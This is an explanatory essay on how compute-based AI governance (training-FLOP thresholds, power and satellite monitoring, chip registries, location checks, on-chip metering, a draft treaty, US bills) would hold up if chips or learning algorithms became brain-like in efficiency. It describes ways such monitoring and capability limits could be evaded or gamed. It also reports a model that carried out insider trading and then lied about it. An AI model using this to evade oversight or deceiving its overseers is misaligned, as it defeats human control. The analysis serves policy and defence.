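Some harms depend on what a system can do, regardless of how much better the best systems are. An AI that can guide someone through making and releasing a new virus is just as dangerous in year 5 as in year 1, and by then many more people can build such an AI.

The number of developers matters even if almost all of them are careful. Suppose each developer with such a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With five developers, the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5%. With 1,000, it is about 63%, and defences would have to make each developer about 200 times less likely to cause a catastrophe to bring the risk back to 0.5%.

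Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers' stronger systems could provide much of that defence. These developers could offer tools that detect cyberattacks or disinformation produced by weaker models. Even if their models stopped improving, they could run far more copies than an attacker. This advantage would be greatest against individuals and much smaller against a hostile state, which could train models close to the frontier.

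They also see several ways it could fail. Attack may be easier than defence in some fields, and biology is their main worry. A very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Some defences would need powers that people may not want to grant, such as reading private messages to detect manipulation or letting an AI act on sensitive networks without human approval. Companies may not build defences unless governments pay for them. And if the most advanced systems are hard to control, using them for defence creates a new danger.

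Byrnes doubts that the people in charge would use their systems this way even if they had them under tight control. He compares the situation to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that can make viruses more infectious or deadly. In 2023, he wrote that many clever people and powerful institutions were failing to ban it. Most weren't trying, a few were trying and failing, and some were making the problem worse. He expects much the same with AI. He therefore thinks that a system's ability to cause a pandemic depends mainly on its absolute capability, and that one as good at science as John von Neumann would probably be capable enough.

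The comparison is more convincing for biology than for computer security. Software companies already have customers who will pay for safer products, and a company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to all of them. Protection against a new virus takes vaccines, better ventilation and stocks of equipment, which governments mostly have to pay for before an outbreak. Pilz and colleagues largely agree with Byrnes here. They accept that defence and compute oversight may both be inadequate if AI lets individuals cause great harm, and say governments may then have to restrict some research. They disagree with him mainly about how likely the leaders are to use the time they have.

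### What a visible frontier tells a government

Today's largest AI projects are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. A government could also have the legal authority to inspect buildings and demand records, which Epoch AI lacks.

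Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the sites it tracked held only 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. If the brain computes at the rate of Carlsmith's middle estimate, 1,000 H100s could match thirty years of its computation in eleven days while drawing less than 1 megawatt.

Finding a site also doesn't reveal what happens inside it. Companies can use one building to train a new model, answer questions for millions of people, or both at once. Epoch AI lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, including Anthropic and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, so the site's total power use isn't enough to determine which of them is training what.

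As long as capability depends on large budgets and the leaders' methods are at least as good as everyone else's, most new dangers will probably appear first at the biggest sites, where a government can watch for them. But continued growth at those sites would not show that dangerous AI still needs a large footprint, because the leaders could be building ten-gigawatt data centres in the same year that someone repeats their old results on a few racks of chips.

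## Which rules and monitoring methods would fail, and which would survive?

Much more energy-efficient chips would mainly defeat monitoring methods that rely on electricity use. Algorithms that learned much more efficiently would do more damage, because dangerous AI would need fewer operations and fewer chips, and nearly every compute-based tool counts one or the other.

There are three possibilities: chips become as energy-efficient as brains, algorithms learn as efficiently as brains, or both happen. Based on Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's compute, chips would have to become about 35 times as energy-efficient as the H100. Algorithms would have to cut the compute needed to train a 10^26 FLOP model about 100-fold, to the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in thirty years.

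| Tool | Brain-like energy efficiency | Brain-like learning efficiency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Unaffected | Misses dangerous models unless lowered | Misses dangerous models unless lowered |
| Power and heat monitoring | Finds only the very largest sites | Still finds large sites, but misses small dangerous projects | Misses almost all dangerous projects |
| Chip export controls | Unaffected | Can't prevent training, but limit how many copies can run | Can't prevent training, but limit how many copies can run |
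| Chip registry and location checks | Still work | Work only if they cover very small clusters | Work only if they cover very small clusters |
| On-chip metering | Still works | Works only with lower limits and on nearly every capable chip | Works only with lower limits and on nearly every capable chip |
| Site inspection | Works if inspectors know where to go | Too many possible sites | Too many possible sites, with few outward signs |
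| Cloud records and identity checks | Still work | Miss small customers and privately owned chips | Miss small customers and privately owned chips |
| International training cap | Holds, but depends more on chip tracking | Fails unless it covers single chips | Fails unless it covers single chips |

### If chips matched the brain's energy efficiency

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, over 100 days on chips that average 40% of their peak speed. Each H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the developer needs about 29,000 of them. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw about 20.5 megawatts. Chips 35 times as efficient would draw about 0.6 megawatts for the same work.

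The developer's legal duties would be the same, because the training run would still take 10^26 FLOP. But the run would be much harder to notice from outside. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so if they used 35 times less electricity, the heat visible in infrared images would also fall 35-fold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty and rates methods for enforcing it. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one H100 chip. For checking on other countries, it rates power monitoring and satellite images as very useful at sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Today, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 7 megawatts. With chips 35 times as efficient, a 7-megawatt site would hold 350,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the 10^26 FLOP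 run in about eight days.

The largest sites would probably stay visible to power monitoring, because leading companies have so far responded to better efficiency by buying more chips. Monitoring would mainly miss smaller projects, including some that exceed 10^26 FLOP.

The number of chips to track depends on their speed, not on their energy use. If chipmakers used the whole efficiency gain to save power, a chip as fast as an H100 would draw 20 watts, and the developer would still need 29,000 of them. If they instead kept each chip at 700 watts and made it 35 times as fast, the developer would need about 840. A rule that counts H100-equivalents would cover both cases, since each faster chip would count as 35, but 840 chips would be easier to lose track of than 29,000.

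American export controls also ignore energy use. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do each second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. An H100 that ran on 20 watts would have the same TPP and face the same restrictions.

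### Tracking chips instead of electricity

A government that can't rely on electricity use to find data centres can track chips instead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this even with today's chips. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and better methods of distributed training could let many small sites train a model together. Chips come from a few suppliers, so a government can follow them from the factory.

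The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to enter every cluster above a set size in a chip registry, including serial numbers and the connections between chips. It would require them to update the registry at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

**Location checks** test whether a chip is where the registry says it is. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. Several servers can narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than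 $1 million over several years. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key could fake the reply.

The United States may soon require location checks for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill in November. The act would verify chips' locations through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the act, said representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had privately told him the company could meet them. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that much of the technology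 is already in Nvidia's chips.

The law's strength would depend on which method officials chose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring a security mechanism.

**On-chip mechanisms** could show what a chip is doing as well as where it is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a "guarantee" processor to each AI chip, inside the same tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could count operations or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but Ansari rates the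 technology as still needing research.

Rival governments would also have to trust the factory that made these processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, the chance that they catch at least one of n compromised devices is:

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^n

That is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices but only about 10% for 100. Sampling at this rate works fairly well as long as a dangerous project needs thousands of chips, and much less well if 100 are enough.

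**Site inspection** needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and rerun a sample of the work the operator says the chips did. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in a similar way, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Ansari rates inspection as ready to use, but it requires a lot of staff, and inspectors first have to know which buildings to visit.

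None of these methods depends on how much electricity a chip uses, but they do depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processors at around 90%. ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Better energy efficiency wouldn't necessarily reduce this concentration. If the gains come from smaller transistors, only the companies with the best equipment will be able to make the chips. *The Closing Window* adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. The supply chain could therefore stay easy to monitor long after power use stopped being a useful signal.

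But the concentration could also end for other reasons. China is building its own chip industry, and the assessments Ansari reviews differ on how far behind it is. A brain-inspired design might also save energy when made with older processes, which many more factories can use.

Governments also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so a registry that covered only new chips would leave a large gap.

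On-chip metering could replace power monitoring, but it would take time too. Ansari cites an estimate that, if work began now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, chips would match the brain's energy efficiency between 2033 and 2037, so on-chip metering might be ready only just before power monitoring lost most of its value.

### If algorithms learned as efficiently as brains

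The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is a good test of how better learning would affect compute governance, because it includes nearly every tool in the table. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. The cap on further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

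The treaty would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size, running 8-bit arithmetic at half of its peak speed, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider somewhat impractical.

Sixteen H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year, so they would take five years to reach 10^24, the level the treaty bans. If algorithms became 100 times as efficient, the same cluster, which nobody would be monitoring, would achieve in one year what takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP today. That is 20 times the treaty's level and twice the EU threshold.

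The next table uses the treaty authors' faster assumptions. The third column shows how long each cluster would take to do the work of 10^24 of today's FLOP if methods were 100 times better:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time with methods 100 times better | Power and satellite monitoring of other countries | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 17 minutes | Very useful | Day 1 |
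| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | Satellites somewhat useful | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 28 hours | Not useful | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 7 days | Not useful | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | 4 months | Not useful | Never |

Sales records, mandatory reports and whistleblowers would help find clusters as small as 16 chips. Scher and colleagues list no method that would find a single chip.

The coalition could lower its limits 100-fold to make up for the better algorithms. It would then ban training above 10^22 FLOP, and the largest unmonitored cluster would be about a sixth as fast as an H100, or roughly as fast as one or two high-end gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

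Ordinary progress could cause the same problem more slowly. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then in about two and a half years a dangerous system that needs 16 H100s today would need only one.

This is why the treaty would restrict research as well as hardware. It would limit work on methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They admit that the treaty would fail if an alternative to deep learning succeeded with far less compute.

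At Byrnes's upper guess of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, training a brain-like AGI would legally require approval, and its new learning method wouldn't be on the approved list. But 16 H100s could finish the training in about two weeks outside any monitored facility. The ban would apply, but monitoring hardware wouldn't reveal the project, so the coalition would have to learn of it from a person.

Inspecting monitored sites would also get harder. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator shows what its chips did and proves that too little time remained for a prohibited training run. Ten thousand H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year at 40% of peak speed, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 0.8% of their yearly work. If 10^22 FLOP were enough for a prohibited run, it would take 0.008%, or less than an hour of the chips' time, and the operator would have to account for almost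 all of the year.

Limits on the connections between chips would also become less effective. Today's training methods move far more data between chips than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. But if training methods became 100 times more efficient, 128 H100s could by themselves match today's 10^26 FLOP run in about seven and a half months.

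Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but they think this would do little harm because their system would still cover the most powerful models. That is reasonable as long as powerful models need a lot of chips, but with brain-like learning they no longer would.

Chip controls would still limit how many copies of a system anyone could run. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at human speed, 16 H100s can run about 16 copies, and a workforce of a million needs about a million H100s. A small group could build a human-level system but couldn't match the output of a large company or state. Limiting the number of copies would offer little protection, though, if one copy were enough to help someone design a virus.

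### If both happened

With brain-like chips and brain-like learning, the developer in the earlier example would need about 290 chips of H100 speed instead of 29,000. Together they would draw 5.9 kilowatts, about as much as three electric kettles. If chipmakers used the energy gain to make each chip faster instead of cutting its power use, the developer would need eight or nine chips.

Either set would still be far above the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so a complete registry would include it. However, the combination removes a government's backup, which is to compare the registry with electricity records and satellite images. That comparison reveals a large gap when chips use a lot of power, but it wouldn't reveal an unregistered set drawing 5.9 kilowatts.

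### Do the rules fit analog and spiking chips?

TPP and FLOP counts work best for chips that perform a known number of operations at a known precision, and some brain-inspired chips don't. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes analog designs that work without a clock signal, so they have no fixed number of steps per second to put into the TPP formula.

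The precision of an analog chip is also open to argument because it depends on noise, so two laboratories could give the same chip different TPP scores. A grid of a million analog multipliers that produced ten million sets of results a second would perform 10 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second. Its TPP would be 160 if the results were accurate to 8 bits and 80 if they were accurate to 4.

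Spiking chips make it unclear which operations to count. If a network's neurons fire as rarely as the brain's, it performs less than a hundredth as many operations as a network that updates every synapse 100 times a second. An export rule based on peak speed might count every update the chip could make, but a training-compute threshold counts only the operations a system performs. If a spiking network could learn as much as a conventional one of the same size, it might match a 10^26 FLOP training run with fewer than 10^24 operations. The hardware would then weaken the threshold as well as save energy.

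California's compute threshold includes integer operations, so it would probably cover a spiking chip's additions. The EU's threshold counts only floating-point operations, so the Commission might have to individually designate a model trained on such a chip.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) argues that FLOP-based rules may overlook powerful neuromorphic systems, and uses IBM's NorthPole as its main example. But NorthPole is a poor example because it is a digital chip without spikes, and its operations are easy to count. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (2026) also lists it as designed only for inference, so training thresholds wouldn't apply to the work it does. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* suggests measuring the energy and time a system takes per token. But energy per token wouldn't separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, because a small, weak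 model also uses little energy.

Export controls can cover unfamiliar chips if officials can score them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products using the three American criteria: total processing performance (TPP), performance density (TPP divided by chip area) and intended market. It found that even a CPU would need an export licence if it passed the performance thresholds. But the regulation, as published by CustomsMobile, requires exporters to add up the TPP of every chip in a licence application, which they can't do if a chip has no agreed score. Officials can change the criteria, as they did in an October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023).

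The treaty's cluster limit also applies to memory, at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. A chip has to store a model to run it, however it does the arithmetic, so this limit would still make sense for an analog or spiking system. The treaty's definition of training also covers learning methods other than today's. However, the treaty defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, so an efficient analog chip made with an older process would not count.

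Training thresholds are also hard to apply to chips that learn while they work. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* describes Darwin3, a spiking chip whose connections can change during use. A brain-like system might never finish training. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it would pass the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP after about four months of ordinary use. Counting all of that computation as training would require inspectors to monitor every such system in use, while counting only the computation before release could leave out most of what the system learned.

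### Which losses could governments reverse?

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He lists 15 pathways and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can operate and spread without people |
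| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

None of the 15 pathways on the list is an improvement in chips' energy efficiency. A brain-like learning algorithm, however, would be a new paradigm, a pathway that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't take back a method once it has been published, though they can repair a monitoring system or return to negotiations.

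Some pathways also make others more likely or more harmful. Better algorithms could lead to a dangerous model, which someone could then release. Untracked chips make algorithmic progress more dangerous because better algorithms can then run on more unmonitored hardware.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, and he says nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are. For example, no one can say how many untracked chips would be too many. He takes this as a reason to act early. A government less worried about AI could just as easily take it as a reason to wait for better evidence.

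All of these plans focus on training because inference is much harder to control. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, a cluster small enough to go unmonitored under the treaty. Governments would have to find and monitor far smaller clusters to stop people from running a dangerous model than to stop them from training it.

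Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because its developer couldn't prove that every copy was gone. Training normally creates many copies on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Inspectors would also have to judge what a running model was doing. Checking that a cluster isn't training a new model is easier than checking that an existing model isn't helping with weapons or AI research. Scher and colleagues decided that their treaty could leave existing models alone because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to advance AI research much. It is harder to argue that now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

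With today's training methods, governments have one good opportunity to intervene, when a developer gathers thousands of chips to train a model. Brain-like learning could remove that opportunity. If Byrnes is right that such a system could be trained on little more hardware than it takes to run, controlling training would become about as hard as controlling inference.

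## How could governance adapt if compute stopped being a good signal?

Governments could respond to more efficient training by lowering their compute thresholds. They could also base rules on what a model can do or how much its developer spends, restrict which research people may publish, or assume that dangerous abilities will spread and prepare for that. Nearly all of these approaches would still work on large AI companies, but they would be much harder to apply to a small group with a brain-like learning method.

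### Lowering the thresholds

A regulator who lowers a threshold can leave the rest of the law alone. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold a year keeps that ability covered. But each cut also brings in more harmless models. This table extends Heim and Koessler's estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, and assumes that chips average 40% of their peak speed:

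| Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Who could afford it (rough guide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $70 million | 29,000 | Large AI companies, well-funded start-ups |
| 10^25 | $7 million | 2,900 | Many start-ups |
| 10^24 | $700,000 | 290 | Small companies, large university projects |
| 10^23 | $70,000 | 29 | Ordinary research groups |
| 10^22 | $7,000 | 3 | Hobbyists |

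According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, more than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP at a time when no known model had passed 10^26. In 2017, only two had passed 10^23.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that regulators could become overwhelmed if they have to test too many models. Cohere is an AI company that testing rules might cover, but the arithmetic supports its warning. If a thorough evaluation keeps ten experts busy for a month, testing five models a year would take about four full-time experts, testing 200 would take about 170, and testing 10,000 would take more than 8,000.

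Lighter duties for smaller models would reduce the work of regulation. One 2024 proposal would have required only registration and standard tests for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for those trained with more. This works if smaller training runs produce less dangerous models. With brain-like learning, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might be as capable as one that takes 10^26 today, but its developer would still have the lightest duties.

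Lower thresholds also meet political resistance. In October 2026, the technology investor David Sacks criticised a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley".

The burden probably becomes unworkable somewhere between 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, where many developers are not companies and own too few chips for a government to find. Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like AGI would take less than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is near the bottom of that range.

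### Testing for dangerous abilities

Regulators could keep a compute threshold as a first filter and use tests to decide which models need safeguards. If dangerous models began to fall below the threshold, regulators could require some testing of every general-purpose model. Tests of what a model can do don't depend on how much compute was used to train it, so they would work on a brain-like system too. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* already includes performance on evaluations in its definition of a frontier model, alongside computing power, computing cost, revenue and research spending.

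Tests, though, find an ability only if testers look for it and know how to bring it out. Fine-tuning, better prompts and other changes after training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 times the compute would, and sometimes more than 20 times. Months after GPT-4's release, the evaluation group Apollo Research showed that the model could carry out insider trading and then lie about it, though nobody had told it to do either.

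A test of a model's intended use can also miss what the model can do if someone changes its goal. MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, normally searched for molecules with low toxicity. When researchers had it search for the most toxic ones, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some were known chemical agents, and others were new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

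Even a correct score may be hard to interpret. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett writes that benchmarks often fail to capture important abilities, and that nobody has a good way to convert a score into a level of risk. A model that shows testers how to make a weapon is clearly dangerous, but one that fails may still succeed with better prompts.

The European Commission can designate a model far below its threshold, but it also has to know that the model exists. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can test it, but by then people have copies that no regulator can recall. If the developer keeps the model private, the regulator depends on the developer, a cloud company or an employee to report it.

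Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and perhaps permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These measures suit a company with hundreds of employees better than a group of five friends, which would have no inspector and few potential whistleblowers.

Tests also come later than a compute count, because a developer can calculate FLOP before training but must at least partly train a model before testing it. And if legal duties begin only when a test finds something dangerous, developers have a reason not to test. Requiring a basic test from everyone would remove that incentive, but thousands of developers with harmless models would have to pay for it.

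### Regulating the company instead of the model

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules that apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount. The rules would often focus on how the company works, including its safety procedures, though some could concern its models' properties. A company couldn't avoid them by training a model with slightly fewer FLOP. The rules would also stay useful if chips and algorithms improved, as long as the leading companies kept spending the savings on larger projects.

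Spending is a better test than revenue, which the American state laws use to decide which developers have the heavier duties. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post about a draft federal bill, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with more than $3 billion in funding and no revenue. The company could easily have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Under that draft, smaller developers would publish a transparency report only when they released a model, so a company that released nothing could train such a model without disclosing it.

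Neither test would find a small group with a cheap method. Byrnes's upper guess is that training a brain-like AGI would take about $14,000 of rented computing. If the work also took thirty person-years at $500,000 each, salaries would add $15 million. A spending threshold of $1 billion would be more than 60 times that total. A threshold low enough to cover the group would also cover many ordinary software companies, most of which don't train AI models.

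### What the federal bills would count

Three bills in the US Congress in December 2026 would create a federal regulator for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and reports that none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties based on revenue and spending | Transparency reports, with safety frameworks and audits for large developers |
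| MONITOR Act (introduced 3 December) | Advanced AI models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier AI models | Government safety standards and testing before internal or external use |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed triggers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both conditions, one that spent $3 billion but had no revenue would have only the basic duties. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix this by making such a company a "large" developer.

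The bill's compute threshold would be harder to fix. The July version lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law if dangerous models began to need fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The threshold also limits the bill's emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a "frontier model" that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a brain-like system trained with 10^24 operations wouldn't meet the definition.

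According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's public register would list only the large tier and above, so small developers would also be absent from it.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, refers to frontier models without giving a numerical threshold. In it, Jacobs says the law would adapt as the technology changes. How well it did so would depend on the final definition of a frontier model. A regulator could cover a brain-like system if it could designate models for their abilities, but not if it had to use a fixed FLOP count.

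Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the compute needed for an ability fell tenfold a year, it would fall about 32-fold in that time, so an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 by then.

### Limiting capability itself

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Such a limit requires a way to measure capability. Hashim and colleagues call the act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development.

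The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made such a proposal in November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

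Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a sample, the model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln p over the whole sample, and:

perplexity = e^L

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

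A large advantage of limiting perplexity instead of FLOP is that the limit would still apply if a new algorithm reached it with a thousandth of the compute. Compute thresholds rely on the link between compute and loss, which better algorithms weaken.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. He also thinks it is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

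Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task, such as writing working programs, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models this way. It could also train a model to predict the test text slightly worse while keeping its other abilities.

A small amount of cheating could make a big difference. In the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small modern Transformers, the loss can't fall below 1.9, and ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the loss above that. If a model's loss were 2.0, ten times the compute would lower its perplexity from about 7.39 to 7.25, a drop of only 2%. The exact figures would differ for a large model and another sample of text, but a regulator would still need very precise measurements.

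Perplexity is also a better measure of language models than of brain-like AI. People can learn to run a laboratory without practising predicting the next word of a text. A brain-like AI might learn in a similar way, in which case a perplexity test could greatly underestimate its abilities.

A broad set of tests would be harder to game and could include practical work. But companies would have to agree on the tests and on what counts as human ability. Those that stopped at a limit could also lose customers to a competitor that didn't. Such an agreement could slow the largest companies, which might be enough if only they were close to a dangerous system. A small group that never joined could ignore the limit unless a law applied it to everyone.

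### Restricting research

If a method made it possible to build dangerous AI with little compute, governments could try to stop people from finding or publishing it. Barnett argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on AI research. Otherwise, better algorithms would let people train dangerous models below any compute limit, eventually perhaps on a single consumer graphics card. The restrictions would have to be in place before such a method was published, because nobody could take it back afterward.

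Barnett would ideally limit the restrictions to research that increases general AI capabilities, so that work on safer, specialised systems could continue. Governments could track researchers through regular interviews, and a secret project might attract attention if it recruited many of them.

Barnett also describes how this could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refused to take part. Governments might keep classified AI programmes and refuse to show them to foreign inspectors. Even a country with no secret programme would have trouble proving that to its rivals. And if AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking human researchers would achieve much less.

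The experiments that lead to a brain-like method may also be too small to notice, as those behind the Transformer would have been. The method might come from outside the AI industry, since some entrants in the BabyLM Challenge study how children learn language and neuroscientists study how the cortex learns. A rule broad enough to cover everyone who might find the method would restrict a lot of ordinary science.

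Restricting publication of research that reduces the compute AI needs would be a serious loss to freedom of inquiry, even for people who worry about the danger. Such research also lowers electricity use and lets universities work on problems that only rich companies can now afford. Officials would have to judge which findings were too useful to publish, often before anyone knew what the findings could do. Independent researchers would have trouble checking those decisions if they couldn't see the work.

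A case in cryptography shows how governance might work without compute as a signal. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and withheld their methods. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

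The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argued that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The two companies' separate discoveries support her point, because neither could have stopped the other by keeping its result secret. But her argument applies less well to a brain-like algorithm. Cryptographers can respond to a weakness by switching to a stronger system. Publishing a cheap way to build dangerous AI, however, might help attackers long before anyone had a defence.

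Restricting publication is less drastic than restricting research. Scientists could keep working but share sensitive methods only with approved colleagues. This would delay the spread of a discovery, and a delay of a year or two might be valuable. But someone else could still make the same discovery, and the original discoverers would have a large private advantage.

### Keeping options open

Barnett's other recommendations are for governments that haven't decided whether to restrain AI but might want to later. They should find out where existing AI chips are, reduce smuggling, and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. They should also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from cloud companies instead. That would keep most chips in a few large buildings.

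Barnett would also use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep chip production concentrated. At a minimum, the equipment should go only to countries likely to accept inspections. The United States and China could start building trust by telling each other where their major data centres are.

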